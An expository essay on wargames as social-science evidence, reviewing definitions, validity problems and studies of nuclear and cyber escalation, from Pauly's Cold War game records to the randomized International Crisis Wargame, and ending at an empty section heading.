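# Wargames as Social Science Evidence and Their Limits

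## What a research wargame is and why scholars run them

A wargame is an event in which people enter a scenario, follow rules and make decisions that have consequences inside the game. Armed forces have used wargames for at least two centuries to train officers and to look for flaws in plans. Since about 2018, a group of political scientists has used them to gather evidence about how people decide in international crises. These scholars put players into an invented confrontation, sometimes vary one feature of it at random, and record what the players choose and why.

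Wargames attract scholars because other evidence is scarce. Only one country has used nuclear weapons in war, in August 1945, and no leader has had to decide whether to answer a nuclear attack in kind. Governments came near such decisions in a handful of later crises, but they tend to keep the papers secret for decades. For newer dangers, such as a cyber attack on the systems that control nuclear weapons, there may be no past case to study at all. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) set out the case for the method in *Wargaming for International Relations research* and recommend it for these rare or hidden events. Where good records of real events exist, scholars should normally use those instead, because games take a great deal of time and money and it is hard to draw conclusions about the real world from them.

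### Four features

The three political scientists define wargames by four features: "human players, immersed in scenarios, bounded by rules, and motivated by consequence-based outcomes" (quoted in Tecott 2022, *Article Review 157*, a review for the scholarly forum H-Diplo). Each feature distinguishes wargames from a similar activity.

A wargame differs from a computer simulation in having human players. An ordinary combat model may run a battle thousands of times, but its commanders follow decision rules that the modeller wrote beforehand, so researchers cannot learn from the output how a person would have chosen. The immersive scenario distinguishes a wargame from a military exercise, in which real units move real equipment rather than being represented on a map or in a briefing. This distinction is the least clear of the four, since exercises have scenarios too. An older definition by the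 game designer Peter Perla makes it more directly by excluding the activity of actual forces.

A wargame differs from a discussion in having rules that set who may act, in what order and with what means. Professionals derisively call a discussion presented as a wargame a BOGSAT, short for "bunch of guys sitting around a table". In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006), then chair of the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, argues that an event was not a wargame if its only data are what participants said.

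Wargame players also face the consequences of their choices, unlike respondents in a survey experiment, a questionnaire that randomly assigns people different versions of a short scenario. A survey respondent who chooses to blockade a port only ticks a box, whereas a team that does so in a game must deal with the results in its next move. Determining those results is called adjudication, and it can rely on fixed rules, a model or a referee's judgement.

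This definition does not require a war, so the same format could be used for natural disasters or economic bargaining. The definition is also narrower than common usage, as Schneider conceded in an interview with the Hoover Institution, where she directs a wargaming programme. When she began collecting historical games, she found that earlier generations had also applied the term to board games, video games and officials talking through a crisis at a table. She uses the strict definition for the games she designs and a looser one for the archive.

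### Three kinds of validity

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a direct telephone line between two leaders makes them less likely to escalate a dispute. The researcher has twenty teams of five students each play the cabinet of an island state whose neighbour has seized three fishing boats. Ten teams, chosen at random, have a direct line to the neighbour's leader (the treatment group), and the other ten do not (the control group). Three teams with a line send a warship, compared with seven without one.

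Internal validity is how confidently the researcher can attribute that difference to the telephone. Drawing lots helps because only chance then decides whether a hot-headed team gets a telephone, but it wouldn't help if a stricter referee ran all the games with telephones. The difference could also be due to luck. The hundred students made only twenty team decisions, and if the telephone had no effect, a gap at least this wide in either direction would still occur about 18 times in 100.

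External validity is the degree to which the result holds for other people, settings and situations, such as serving diplomats or two states that quarrel over a gas field. Ecological validity is the degree to which the students behaved as a real cabinet would in the real situation, where ministers have slept four hours and know that sailors may drown. A game can have ecological validity without external validity. A real cabinet might play the game just as it would govern, but the result might still apply only to disputes over fishing boats.

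### Why a game might resemble a real decision

Lin-Greenberg and colleagues argue for wargames mainly on the basis of ecological validity, and they give four reasons to expect more of it from wargames than from other methods. Games immerse people more deeply. Elite players, who have professional experience in diplomacy, the military or national security, resemble actual decision-makers more closely than the usual survey sample does. Players argue with one another, as ministers and advisers do, whereas a survey records one person answering alone. Players also face the consequences of their own choices.

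Perla and McGrady, two analysts at the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, explain why immersion might matter in *Why Wargaming Works* (2011). They argue that readers of a novel briefly believe what they read and then discount it, partly because they cannot act on it, whereas players must act on the story and so discount it less. They admit that their experimental support is thin. It includes a test in which students who had read a suspenseful account of George Washington's election took longer to confirm that he became the first president.

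All four reasons are arguments from resemblance, and the three political scientists ask other researchers to test them. Rubel's experience counts against at least the last. He reports that players tend to be more aggressive than they would be with lives at stake. Nobody dies, no subordinate commander protests a reckless order, and players have no reason to save anything for after the last move. In Cold War games, the American side regularly lost its amphibious groups because players had left them in exposed positions. If this bias is general, restraint in a game is better evidence about real leaders than escalation is.

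### Five design steps and their price

According to Tecott, the 2022 paper divides the work into five steps and stresses that choices that engage players often make it harder to isolate the effect of any one factor. The paper gives no formula for balancing the two goals, and the balance has to depend on the research question. The telephone example illustrates this trade-off.

In the first step, game design, the researcher decides whether to only observe or also vary something, and how many times to run the game. A two-day crisis played once can unfold at a fairly natural pace, but it yields only one observation. Twenty short games allow a comparison, though players have less time in each to settle into their roles.

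Researchers next choose the players, and a hundred students are much easier to recruit than a hundred former ambassadors. A researcher who insists on elite players will probably run fewer games, with whoever accepts the invitation. Perla and McGrady observe that such players also bring their real relationships into the game. A colonel may defer to a general regardless of the roles they are playing.

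The rules fix the number of moves and teams and the form of adjudication. More moves make the crisis more lifelike, but they also make the games diverge. By the third move, one team may face a blockade and another a peace conference, so the telephone is no longer the only difference between them. Adjudication raises a similar difficulty. Under what Rubel calls free assessment, players plan much as they would in life and umpires judge the results, so teams can try things the designers did not foresee. Rigid assessment applies the same rules and tables to every move, which treats all teams alike but limits them to the moves the rules allow.

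Even rigid rules can mislead if they involve dice and the game runs only once. Rubel describes a teaching game in which a small force scored a hit only on a one or two with a ten-sided die. It scored five hits in a row and crippled a larger fleet. The probability of that is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about three in ten thousand. Over a thousand runs, such an accident would barely change the average, but in a single game it shapes every later decision.

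The fourth step is the scenario, where designers are tempted to add detail. Real country names and plausible news reports draw players in, but they also bring up each player's existing beliefs about those countries. Rubel advises including as much realism as possible, but leaving out factors that have no clear bearing on the game's purpose and may hide the effect under study.

The last step is data collection and analysis. Team members reveal the reasons for a decision when they argue openly, but Perla and McGrady concede that it is hard to record what happened and why in enough detail to learn from it later. Researchers can give players a questionnaire after each move and compare answers across teams, but this reminds the players that they are in a study.

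### Tecott's objections

Rachel Tecott, who teaches at the Naval War College, calls the 2022 paper a major contribution but also criticizes it. Her most serious criticism is that although wargames may well be more realistic than surveys, they may not be realistic enough to support conclusions about the world. If a scenario involves the destruction of cities, for example, it is a leap to assume that players think as leaders would under such stress. The authors' reply, so far as they have one, is that this is a question for research, which is candid but leaves the method's central claim as a hypothesis.

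She adds that players respond to one particular "road to war", the chain of events that opens the game, and that they might behave differently after another. Running the same scenario more times cannot fix this problem of external validity. The authors themselves warn that portraying the adversary is also hard. Somebody has to decide how the other side reacts, and if that person misjudges a foreign government, the players are responding to unrealistic behaviour.

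Tecott thinks adjudication gets too little attention in the paper. Referees work under time pressure, usually out of sight and often with teaching aims of their own, and they sometimes steer a game where they want it to go. Rubel saw something similar in 2000 at the Naval War College's large annual Global War Game, which was exploring fast, networked command. A small cell of experts working for the game's controllers played the national leadership. Under pressure from the game's directors, the cell made quick, aggressive decisions that let the commanders below it strike first and win by a wide margin. The conclusion afterwards was that speed of command was a very good thing. Rubel thinks the leadership cell was too unrealistic for the game to support that conclusion.

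Tecott's last objection is that the authors' advice seems inconsistent. They tell scholars to use games to explain why outcomes occur, not to predict them, yet they also want games to test theories. A theory about what causes escalation implies something about when escalation becomes more likely, so testing the theory also tests a prediction, if only a probabilistic one. Tecott suspects that the authors undersell their method.

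She seems right about this, though Rubel's older treatment helps show what the authors may have wanted to avoid. He accepts that valid knowledge is predictive to the extent that it identifies causes and effects, but denies that a game can predict how a war will go, because too many accidents intervene. In the telephone example, a researcher could claim after enough games that hotlines make warships less likely, but no number of games would justify claiming that the next seizure of fishing boats will end peacefully.

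### Art or science

Political scientists joined a dispute that professional wargamers had been having for years. Some wargamers value games chiefly for the experience they give players. Perla and McGrady call a game a "story-living" experience and want it to prepare leaders for shocks that nobody can forecast. They argue that probabilities influence budgets while consequences affect people's emotions and values, and that a leader who has felt the consequences of an unlikely disaster in a game will ask better questions before a real one. Their main example is the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s, which helped train the commanders who won the Pacific war.

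Rubel bases his defence of insight on the kind of problem that wargames address. He borrows a scale of uncertainty from John Hanley, who wrote a dissertation on wargaming. At one end are problems that engineers can simply solve. Further along are problems with known odds, such as the chance that a submarine is in a given stretch of sea, and problems that depend on an opponent's free choice. At the far end, which includes much of war, nobody is sure which factors matter. He argues that such loosely structured problems need a loosely structured tool, which produces what he calls "indicative" knowledge. This knowledge can point to possibilities and likely causal links without proving them.

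The opposing camp wants research standards. Compton (2019), an analyst in the US defence secretary's office, had read many game reports. In *The Obstacles on the Road to Better Analytical Wargaming*, he complains about million-dollar games that conclude that cyber will be very important in future warfare, and about players who come away delighted but cannot name one thing they learned. His office developed an alternative in which a six-month study might use up to five rigidly adjudicated games and run 20 to 30 sessions, while other analysts checked the games' assumptions with models.

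Bartels warns in *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* that games look simpler than they are, so officials assume that designing them takes no special skill. In *Five theoretical challenges for analytical wargaming* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019), Barzashka acknowledges that technique has improved and asks for more theoretical work on what people can know through a game. Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer say in *Wargaming as a Methodology* (2021) that the "guild-like communities" around wargaming have often resisted advances in social science.

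In defense of wargaming, Sepinsky (2021) reports in *Is It a Wargame?* that some of the most rigorous games he took part in had little effect on their sponsors, while many that he put together quickly got sponsors thinking hard about their plans. This is a fair point about usefulness, but a game can influence people and still be wrong. Perla and McGrady themselves give an example. In Dark Winter, a 2001 game about a smallpox attack, the designers assumed that each case would infect ten others, a rate that Perla and McGrady consider much too high. Former senator Sam Nunn, who had played the president, then told Congress that the game had shown him the country was unprepared.

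Much of the disagreement is about two different kinds of game. NATO's wargaming handbook distinguishes learning games, whose insights are for the players, from analytic games, whose insights come from the decisions players make. Perla and McGrady mostly defend learning games, while Compton attacks bad examples of analytic games. Rubel partly agrees with both sides. He argues that games cannot prove anything, but he concludes by calling for common standards and a refereed journal, because without them nobody can reliably tell insight from "valid-looking garbage".

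Scholars need the second product, but they have not settled which standards to apply. Banks, in *Admitting what we know & knowing what that means*, argues that few wargames, as actually run, fit the dominant scientific model of tight controls and many repetitions. He says that explaining a single case in depth is also science, and so is discovering how several factors combine to produce an outcome. The design depends on the aim, with loose or semi-rigid rules and a full narrative for explaining a single case, and rigid rules and a record of decisions and outcomes for comparing strategies. By that reasoning, a scholar who reads old government games closely, as Pauly has, can hope to explain what happened in them and notice a mechanism at work. Estimating how much one factor matters requires repeated games with random assignment, like those Schneider and Lin-Greenberg have run.

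## What the records of past government games show

From the late 1950s to the early 1970s, senior US officials spent days at a time playing out invented crises, and a stenographer often recorded what they said afterwards. Pauly (2018) used these records in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* to ask why no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this, because the United States also held back against opponents without nuclear weapons, such as North Vietnam.

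Pauly tested five explanations from earlier scholarship for why leaders avoid using nuclear weapons. Leaders might fear retaliation (deterrence) or judge that conventional weapons would be enough (practicality). They might worry that a first use would weaken a useful tradition of restraint (precedent), or that others would condemn them or their country (reputation). They might also believe that using nuclear weapons is morally wrong (ethics). This moral aversion is central to the "nuclear taboo" described by the political scientist Nina Tannenwald.

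### Where the 26 games came from

The games grew out of work by the economist Thomas Schelling and the MIT political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield. In a 2023 podcast interview with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, Pauly said that earlier designers tended to announce the last round in advance and sometimes banned nuclear weapons. Schelling and Bloomfield did neither, so players always had to consider nuclear weapons and could not wait for a known last round to use one without consequences. Their teams sat in separate rooms and could negotiate and send signals as well as fight. The Pentagon later set up an office for such games and brought Schelling in to run them.

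Pauly searched MIT's archives and then several presidential ones. Archivists rarely keep a game's papers together, so he reconstructed each game from invitations, players' reports and the official post-game report. The most valuable document was the transcript of the closing discussion, in which the opposing teams met and explained their moves to each other. Of the games he surveyed, he kept 26, played between 1958 and 1972, that he considered strong tests of the five explanations. For each game, he noted whether a team had used nuclear weapons, then searched the players' words for "deterrence talk", "reputation talk" and so on.

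The players were often very senior. SIGMA I-64, one of the 26 games, was about Vietnam. Schneider told the Hoover Institution that in this game and its sequel that year, colonels, brigadier generals and senior civilians met daily for two weeks and made recommendations to a smaller group of principals. The principals included the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, the CIA director John McCone and the Air Force chief Curtis LeMay. The transcripts leave out names, so Pauly can usually tell who was in the room but not who said what.

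### Two nuclear wars and 24 refusals

Teams used nuclear weapons in only two of the 26 games, both times against a nuclear-armed opponent. They held back against opponents without nuclear weapons, and when a nuclear strike would have given them a military advantage. Pauly had expected more use, since players could have tried a strike just to see what happened.

In his review of the article (*Article Review 120*, 2019), Jan Ludvik, a security scholar at Charles University in Prague, summarizes the reasons players gave. He reports that deterrence came up in twelve games, practicality in nine, reputation in eight, precedent in one, and ethics in two or three (the review gives both figures). Many games contained more than one kind of reason.

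A passage from the game EPSILON 72 shows how Pauly's method works. A player reported that nobody on the team saw "any real role for nuclear weapons in the limited action" they faced, and that the team "could not get anybody to stand up and tell us" that the conflict would not escalate, or that escalation would win anything worth having. Pauly classed this as deterrence. Ludvik thinks it should also count as practicality, and he seems right, because the player first said that the weapons had no use and only then mentioned escalation.

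Both cases of nuclear use came from a series called BETA. In the one that Pauly describes, Soviet forces took West Berlin and NATO tried to fight its way back through East Germany. When the advance stalled, the American team used tactical nuclear weapons, the Soviet team responded with its own, and the Americans then fired missiles from submarines in the Atlantic. The American players considered these missiles part of the same regional battle, but the referees disagreed. They found a plan that the Soviet team had submitted much earlier to attack the continental United States if nuclear weapons arrived from outside the region, and they carried it out. The Americans retaliated, and the game ended in global nuclear war.

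Afterwards, the Soviet players said they had been bluffing and that the referees should have let them reconsider. They may have been excusing themselves, though Pauly is inclined to believe them. The players chose to start a limited nuclear war, but the referees' reading of an old document turned it into a global one. A researcher who recorded only the outcome would miss the referees' role in the escalation.

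### Why two in 26 is not a probability

The 26 games are too few to show that American leaders would have used nuclear weapons in about 8 percent of serious crises. Even if the games had been independent trials of one crisis, a standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 1 percent to 25 percent.

The games were not independent trials. Pauly chose them because they suited his question and he could find their records. Both cases of nuclear use came from one series, whose games could share designers, players and assumptions. The Hoover Institution's *SIGMA II-67 and BETA I Game Report* describes two BETA games run at the same time in the Pentagon in April and May 1967, both on the effects of new strategic weapons such as missile defences.

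The scenarios also differed greatly, but the total counts the games DETEX and POLEX I equally, as one refusal each. The designers of DETEX had tried to make small nuclear weapons look attractive and low in risk, and the players still saw no point in using them, which is fairly strong evidence of restraint. Pauly's appendix describes POLEX I only as a "Poland crisis". Ludvik points out that NATO stood by when Soviet troops invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, so restraint in a similar Polish crisis would need no special explanation.

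Some designers may have wanted to teach restraint. Tecott warns that scholars who use old games should check how the organisers balanced teaching against research, because a designer who wants players to leave with a healthy fear of escalation will build a different game from one who wants to measure that fear. For instance, an instructor can make the other side respond harshly to every threat, and the players' caution then partly reflects what the game was meant to teach.

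Declassification also limits which records researchers can see. According to Ludvik, censors of these files are concerned with real-world data, such as weapons capabilities, and tend to leave the players' arguments alone. This makes the released files more useful, but it doesn't show what remains classified. A game in which teams fought a detailed nuclear war probably contains more secret data than one that ended in negotiations. If so, games with nuclear use are less likely to reach the archives, and Pauly's sample understates how often players used nuclear weapons.

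Even a complete file may not show that one player dominated a team. At MIT, Pauly found a report that ended with a note by a research assistant, who wrote that it would hardly be an exaggeration to say that Walt Rostow, later President Johnson's national security adviser, "was the blue team". Without that note, a reader would mistake one forceful man's opinions for a group decision, and nobody knows how many other games needed a similar note. Later records are less detailed. Schneider says that organisers stopped employing stenographers and that summaries written for a sponsor tend to leave out embarrassing remarks. This makes it hard to extend Pauly's method to recent decades.

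Finally, the players were performing in front of colleagues, and some worried about being known as the person who had suggested nuclear weapons. In one Vietnam game a player proposed dropping a single nuclear bomb to give the Vietnamese a "reason to say quit", and the transcript records that the room laughed. Pauly suspects that the player was LeMay. Officials in a real crisis also care what their colleagues think, but in a real war they would have to weigh that against the deaths of American soldiers. This social pressure weakens the argument that restraint in games is especially convincing because players are usually too aggressive. Rubel's players were careless with imaginary ships, but a general who proposed a nuclear strike in a Pentagon game was risking his real reputation.

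### What the stated reasons are worth

People often misreport their motives, and these players were speaking in front of others. Pauly accepts that this affects the moral arguments most. Someone who thought nuclear weapons were wicked might tell a room of hard-nosed officers that the weapons were unnecessary, because that argument was more likely to win. Moral arguments are nearly absent from the transcripts, but this is weak evidence that the players had no moral objections. Ludvik concludes more firmly from their near absence that most policymakers hardly shared a nuclear taboo.

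The stated reasons still show which arguments officials expected to persuade one another. Decisions about war are also made in meetings, where an argument that nobody dares to make is unlikely to settle the matter. Players often mentioned reputation, and a player who fears condemnation for using nuclear weapons must believe that other people disapprove of using them, whatever the player personally thinks. Pauly presented the research at an earlier seminar as *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*. Whether that title fits his results depends on whether a taboo requires private conviction or only a shared expectation of blame.

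Ludvik's main objection is that the records cannot show that reputation, precedent or ethics would have been enough alone, because each always appeared alongside another reason. Deterrence was the only reason on record in five games, and practicality was the only one in SIGMA I-64. The objection is sound, but Ludvik's test has a similar weakness, because players who gave only one reason may have had others. He also considers about a quarter of the coding decisions debatable and wants fuller explanations of them. Pauly's list of publications, which runs to 2026, includes a working paper on the players' beliefs in Cold War nuclear games but no reply to Ludvik.

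Some evidence suggests that the players took the games seriously. Pauly reports that about 65 percent of 77 participants in MIT games described their emotional involvement as "extreme" or "intense". During the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had played Schelling's games a few months earlier, remarked on how realistic the games had turned out to be.

The SIGMA games offer a rarer check, because many of the officials who played in them went on to run the Vietnam War. In the 1964 games the American side escalated in small steps, and the referees judged that this did little to weaken the Viet Cong. The Johnson administration then did much the same in Vietnam, with similar results. Schneider finds it puzzling that the officials ignored the warning. The match is encouraging for the validity of games, since the players chose in the game what they later chose in office.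 But they may have been rehearsing a policy they already favoured, and people remember SIGMA today largely because it turned out to be right.

### RAND's two Cold War games

Emery (2021), in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, looks for unstated moral motives among the players of two mid-1950s games at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. RAND's mathematicians built one game, and its social scientists built the other in protest. Both groups called theirs the Cold War Game.

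In the mathematicians' game, players jointly managed nineteen countries with simple economies under fixed rules, and everyone could see everyone else's board. The social scientists had regional experts play the governments of the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe. These players submitted their moves in secret to referees, who could leak them, and a "Committee on Nature" added events outside any government's control, such as famines or leaders' deaths. The group played four rounds in 1955 and 1956, and three State Department diplomats joined the last one.

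Players used nuclear weapons several times in the mathematicians' game but never in the social scientists' game. In one round of the mathematicians' game, the superpowers began with hydrogen bombs, and a player representing the Middle East then occupied them both. Nobody in either game seems to have argued that nuclear weapons were immoral, but W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist, recalled that players of the social scientists' game felt "a sense of crushing responsibility" and that people who had called for bold policies became cautious. Emery takes this emotional language as evidence of moral judgement. He argues that the defence experts' jargon left no room for open moral argument, but that a realistic game still made players feel the consequences of their choices.

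This is plausible, and it would explain why Pauly found so little talk of ethics. But Emery overstates the case when he calls the comparison a strong test. The two games had different players, rules, roles and degrees of secrecy, and any of these could have produced the different outcomes. Much of the testimony about the second game comes from its designers and their colleagues. RAND recorded the mathematicians' game but no longer had a machine that could play the recordings, so Emery could not compare how the two sets of players talked.

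The rules suggest a simpler explanation. Emery reproduces the mathematicians' table of losses from a hydrogen bomb attack. At one level, the target lost half its capital and 30 percent of its population, but this level applied only if the attacker had not been hit earlier that year and the target had not been attacked the year before. Otherwise the target lost 30 percent of its capital and 15 percent of its population, except at a third level, where losses were always higher. Striking first could therefore do much more damage than striking back. The players in the round that began with hydrogen bombs may just have been playing well, if similar rules applied.

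*Politically unthinkable* (2024) examines why nuclear weapons are used in the scenarios behind nuclear strategy but not in practice, and recommends that designers include the political obstacles leaders face in real crises. On this view, a game that omits those obstacles can produce nuclear war too often, just as a game built to teach caution can produce it too rarely.

### Six games about cyber weapons

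Schneider's 2017 review, *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons*, compares six strategic games held at the US Naval War College from 2011 to 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. In five of the six, players launched cyber attacks only after destructive attacks with conventional weapons. They were more willing to put forces on nuclear alert than to launch a cyber attack, and they repeatedly said that such an attack could lead to nuclear war.

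They were just as reluctant to retaliate. The American team suffered large cyber attacks in all six games, and the organisers told the players who was responsible, yet no team responded. One player explained that cyber was "different psychologically".

The adversary, the severity of the crisis, the players and the available cyber tools all changed from game to game. This makes the pattern of restraint more convincing than if it had come from six runs of one scenario, because no single opponent or crisis can explain it. Schneider concludes that the restraint probably came from the American side. But the same college ran all the games, and the players were American officials whose country had overwhelming conventional forces. Any of these shared features might have caused the restraint.

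Schneider offers several explanations and says that one cannot tell from the games which are right. Americans may avoid cyber attacks because they are vulnerable to them and can rely on other weapons. They may have extended the nuclear taboo to cyber weapons by false analogy. Their failure to retaliate might instead be because virtual attacks do not provoke the gut reaction that physical ones do. If so, players from other countries should behave the same way.

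In the sixth game, the American team's leader liked risk and used cyber attacks early, followed by a large conventional offensive. Schneider reasonably takes this as a sign that a leader's personality matters, but this was the only game with such a leader, and it differed from the rest in other ways too.

Only repeated runs of that crisis, under both cautious and bold leaders, could show whether the leader made the difference. The Cold War records have the same limitation, and Pauly has said he would like some of those games replayed with their original scenarios to see whether they turn out the same way.

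## Games run as experiments with teams of people

Researchers who want to run the same crisis dozens of times have to keep it short and simple. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran the same three-hour game with 580 players in 115 teams between May 2018 and May 2020. They designed the game, called the International Crisis Wargame, to find out how cyber attacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems leaders use to order and control nuclear weapons, might affect decisions in a crisis.

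Earlier scholarship suggested three possibilities. Leaders who fear losing control of their weapons might use them early, or the uncertainty might make them cautious. The attacker's leaders might also take risks they would otherwise avoid if they believe they can switch off the enemy's missiles.

### One crisis in four versions

Four to six players form the cabinet of "Our State" and choose roles such as head of state or minister of defence. Their neighbour, "Other State", has an equally strong economy, army and nuclear arsenal. In scenario 1, Other State stirs up an uprising in the Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State, and declares the region its own. In scenario 2, it has invaded Our State and is considering using nuclear weapons first. For each scenario, the team writes a response plan and ticks its actions on a list of sixteen, from diplomacy to nuclear attack. Players then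 explain their choices in individual surveys.

The researchers randomly varied whether teams were told they had a cyber exploit and whether they were told they had a cyber vulnerability. The exploit would probably cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons, though nobody knew for how long. The vulnerability meant that Other State could do the same to them. This produced four groups: teams with both, teams with only the exploit, teams with only the vulnerability, and a control group with neither.

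Nobody plays Other State, no referee judges the results, and scenario 2 begins the same way whatever a team did in scenario 1. The researchers chose this one-sided, one-move design to keep control and make the game easy to repeat. Every team faces the same situation, so the plans are directly comparable, and umpires' rulings or dice rolls cannot distort them.

The drawback is that players never learn whether their cyber attack worked or how the enemy responded. Schneider's own definition of a wargame requires consequences, so this game barely qualifies. It is closer to a survey experiment in which a group answers together after a long debate. Schneider and colleagues reply that many plans contained "if-then" steps and that some teams saved the exploit for later, so players were thinking beyond a single move. This is somewhat reassuring, but no team had to deal with the consequences of guessing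 wrong.

### What the teams did

No team used nuclear weapons in scenario 1. The first three sessions ended after that scenario, which left 97 teams for scenario 2. The group sizes below come from a chart in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, and the approximate numbers of teams follow from the percentages.

| What the team had | Teams in scenario 2 | Teams that used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 24 | 21% (about 5) |
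| Exploit and vulnerability | 26 | 11% (about 3) |
| Vulnerability only | 23 | 0 |
| Neither | 24 | 0 |

In scenario 1, 45 percent of the teams with only the exploit used it, but only about half that share of the teams that were also vulnerable did, so the threat of a similar attack seems to have deterred some of them. The threat no longer had this effect in scenario 2, when 82 percent of the exploit-only teams and 92 percent of the teams with both used the exploit. About 15 of the 47 teams without an exploit, a little over 30 percent, still included a cyber attack on Other State's NC3 in their plans.

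Many teams also planned counterforce, meaning attacks to destroy or disable the enemy's nuclear forces. In scenario 2, the written responses of 43 teams included explicit counterforce plans. Twenty of these teams relied on the cyber attack alone, nineteen combined it with other means such as air strikes, and four used only other means. The nineteen matter most here because they planned to follow the cyber attack with bombs or special forces. The twenty mainly confirm that teams used the exploit, since a cyber attack on NC3 is counterforce by definition.

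### Overconfidence or fear

Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in the exploit created the greatest danger, and that fear of being hacked did not push teams to strike first. Their best evidence is that players trusted the exploit but often played down the vulnerability, even though the two handouts had nearly identical wording. Some vulnerable teams planned to patch the flaw, although according to their handout it was unclear how to do so.

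The teams that invented an exploit also seem to support this reading, but the response form may have encouraged them. The form listed a cyber attack on nuclear command and control among its sixteen actions, even for teams that had just read that they had no access to those systems. The form cannot be the whole explanation, since some teams built their written strategy around the attack. One control team planned to "deter nuclear attack by cyber attack on nuclear C3".

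It is harder to tell whether teams used the exploit out of confidence or fear. Players read in their handout that the exploit would probably work, so teams that relied on it were partly just believing their briefing. The reason players most often chose for using it was to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack, which frightened people would also choose. One team with both the exploit and the vulnerability wrote that it had to assume its own system was compromised and would therefore attack the enemy's to buy time.

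Fear also seems to explain the other danger that the researchers report. Some vulnerable teams gave lower-level commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or planned to automate retaliation, so that a cyber attack could not disarm them. In scenario 1, one team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even for a successful attack on NC3 alone. The researchers describe such plans as misplaced confidence in a remedy, but a team looks for a remedy only if it is already worried. However, the games are evidence against the narrower claim that vulnerable leaders will rush to strike first.

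The overconfidence hypothesis did best, but it seems to have been added after the data were collected. When the same three researchers described the game's design in 2021, after the last session, they listed four hypotheses, and none mentioned overconfidence. The 2023 article describes the players' confidence as unexpected. These games are therefore a good source for the idea but a weaker test of it.

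A companion article about the same game, *A Lot of Cyber Fizzle But Not A Lot of Bang* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2022), seems more reassuring. It covers all kinds of cyber operations and finds that they had little influence on the overall violence of the crises. Teams mainly used them to shape the public story alongside diplomacy before war broke out, and to support military operations afterwards. The two articles are compatible, because the 2023 findings concern a single, unusually powerful weapon aimed at an unusually sensitive target. But they are harder to reconcile with the earlier Naval War College games. Players in those games avoided cyber attacks for fear of starting a nuclear war, while many players in the newer games called the exploit the "less escalatory option". Perhaps people are more cautious about cyber weapons in general than about a specific one that an official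 handout recommends.

### What 97 decisions can show

The 97 teams in scenario 2 had 488 members, but each team counts as one observation because its members heard the same arguments and signed the same plan. One player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for wanting to use nuclear weapons. Counting that player and the teammates behind the impeachment as separate observations would make the evidence look several times stronger than it is.

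The article's main text compares percentages without showing how much of the difference could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test is suitable for such small numbers. Suppose that the exploit made no difference and that five of the 48 exploit-only and control teams would have used nuclear weapons anyway. Random assignment would put all five in the exploit-only group about 2.5 percent of the time and all five in the control group equally often, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.05, the conventional threshold. With four such teams, it would be 0.11. Comparing the teams that had both the exploit and the vulnerability with the control group, three of 26 against none of 24, gives about 0.24, which is weak evidence of any difference.

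Comparing all the teams that had an exploit with all the teams that didn't makes the best use of the design. About eight of the 50 teams with an exploit used nuclear weapons, and none of the 47 without one did (p is about 0.006). It is therefore fairly likely that the exploit raised nuclear use in this game. The size of the effect is much less certain, and so is whether being vulnerable as well reduced it. The gap between 21 percent for teams with only an exploit and 11 percent for teams that were also vulnerable would be no surprise if the two groups were really alike (p is about 0.46).

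None of the 24 control teams was prepared to use nuclear weapons, but the true rate could still be above zero. If it were one in ten, a sample of 24 would contain no such teams about 8 percent of the time. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the control group runs from zero to about 14 percent. The comparison with the control group also cannot show whether a vulnerability restrains nuclear use, because the rate cannot fall below zero. The evidence for restraint comes mostly from the surveys, where 60 percent of players on the vulnerability-only teams in scenario 1, and 48 percent in scenario 2, said that the vulnerability had made them more restrained.

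More games would help, but recruiting enough players would be hard. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in nuclear use from 10 to 20 percent, researchers would need about 200 teams in each of two groups. At five players a team, that is 2,000 people, and Schneider and colleagues took two years to recruit 580. The Hoover Institution has ended data collection but publishes the script, handbooks and surveys, so other researchers could add games of their own.

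### A worst-case weapon and a mixed crowd

The researchers deliberately made the exploit extreme. They acknowledge that such a weapon is unlikely to exist unless a state has built a highly centralised NC3 system with very few backups. Earlier studies had found little effect from cyber operations, so the researchers reasoned that if even an extreme exploit changed nothing, weaker ones could safely be ignored. But the exploit did seem to matter, and the design did not test whether a more realistic one, which might fail or disable only part of the system, would matter too. The researchers suggest varying the exploit in future games.

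Schneider (2026) explains in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that how realistic the exploit is depends on the target. A network that runs through a few large hubs can fail after a single successful attack, while one with many small nodes and alternative routes keeps working. Governments may still prefer hubs because they are efficient and easy to control. Schneider expects cyber operations to encourage deliberate nuclear escalation most where a network has few hubs and is separate from conventional forces, because attackers can then be most certain of what they will hit. If this is right, the game's results apply best to countries with that kind of network.

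The players included naval officers in Norway and Argentina, nuclear specialists at Sandia National Laboratories, graduate students at MIT and Tufts, technologists from Silicon Valley, and a former head of state, who played online. Just over half had at least fifteen years of professional experience, and 18 percent were students or in entry-level jobs. About one in six had nuclear expertise.

Random assignment prevents this variety from systematically favouring one group, although a session with only two teams could not include all four versions of the game. The variety also makes the results less likely to reflect the habits of one profession, but it is hard to say whose behaviour the averages describe. Schneider said in The Record's interview *Wargames director Jackie Schneider* that cyber and nuclear experts "play the crises very similarly", differing mainly in detail. That may well be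 true of broad patterns, but only about eight teams used nuclear weapons, which is too few to reveal even a large difference between kinds of players on that decision.

Recruitment may have affected the use of cyber weapons more directly, because people who sign up for a game about such weapons probably expect to use them. The organisers usually advertised a general "international crisis" game, but some players responded to advertisements that mentioned new technologies, including cyber.

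### Seven games about a lost aircraft

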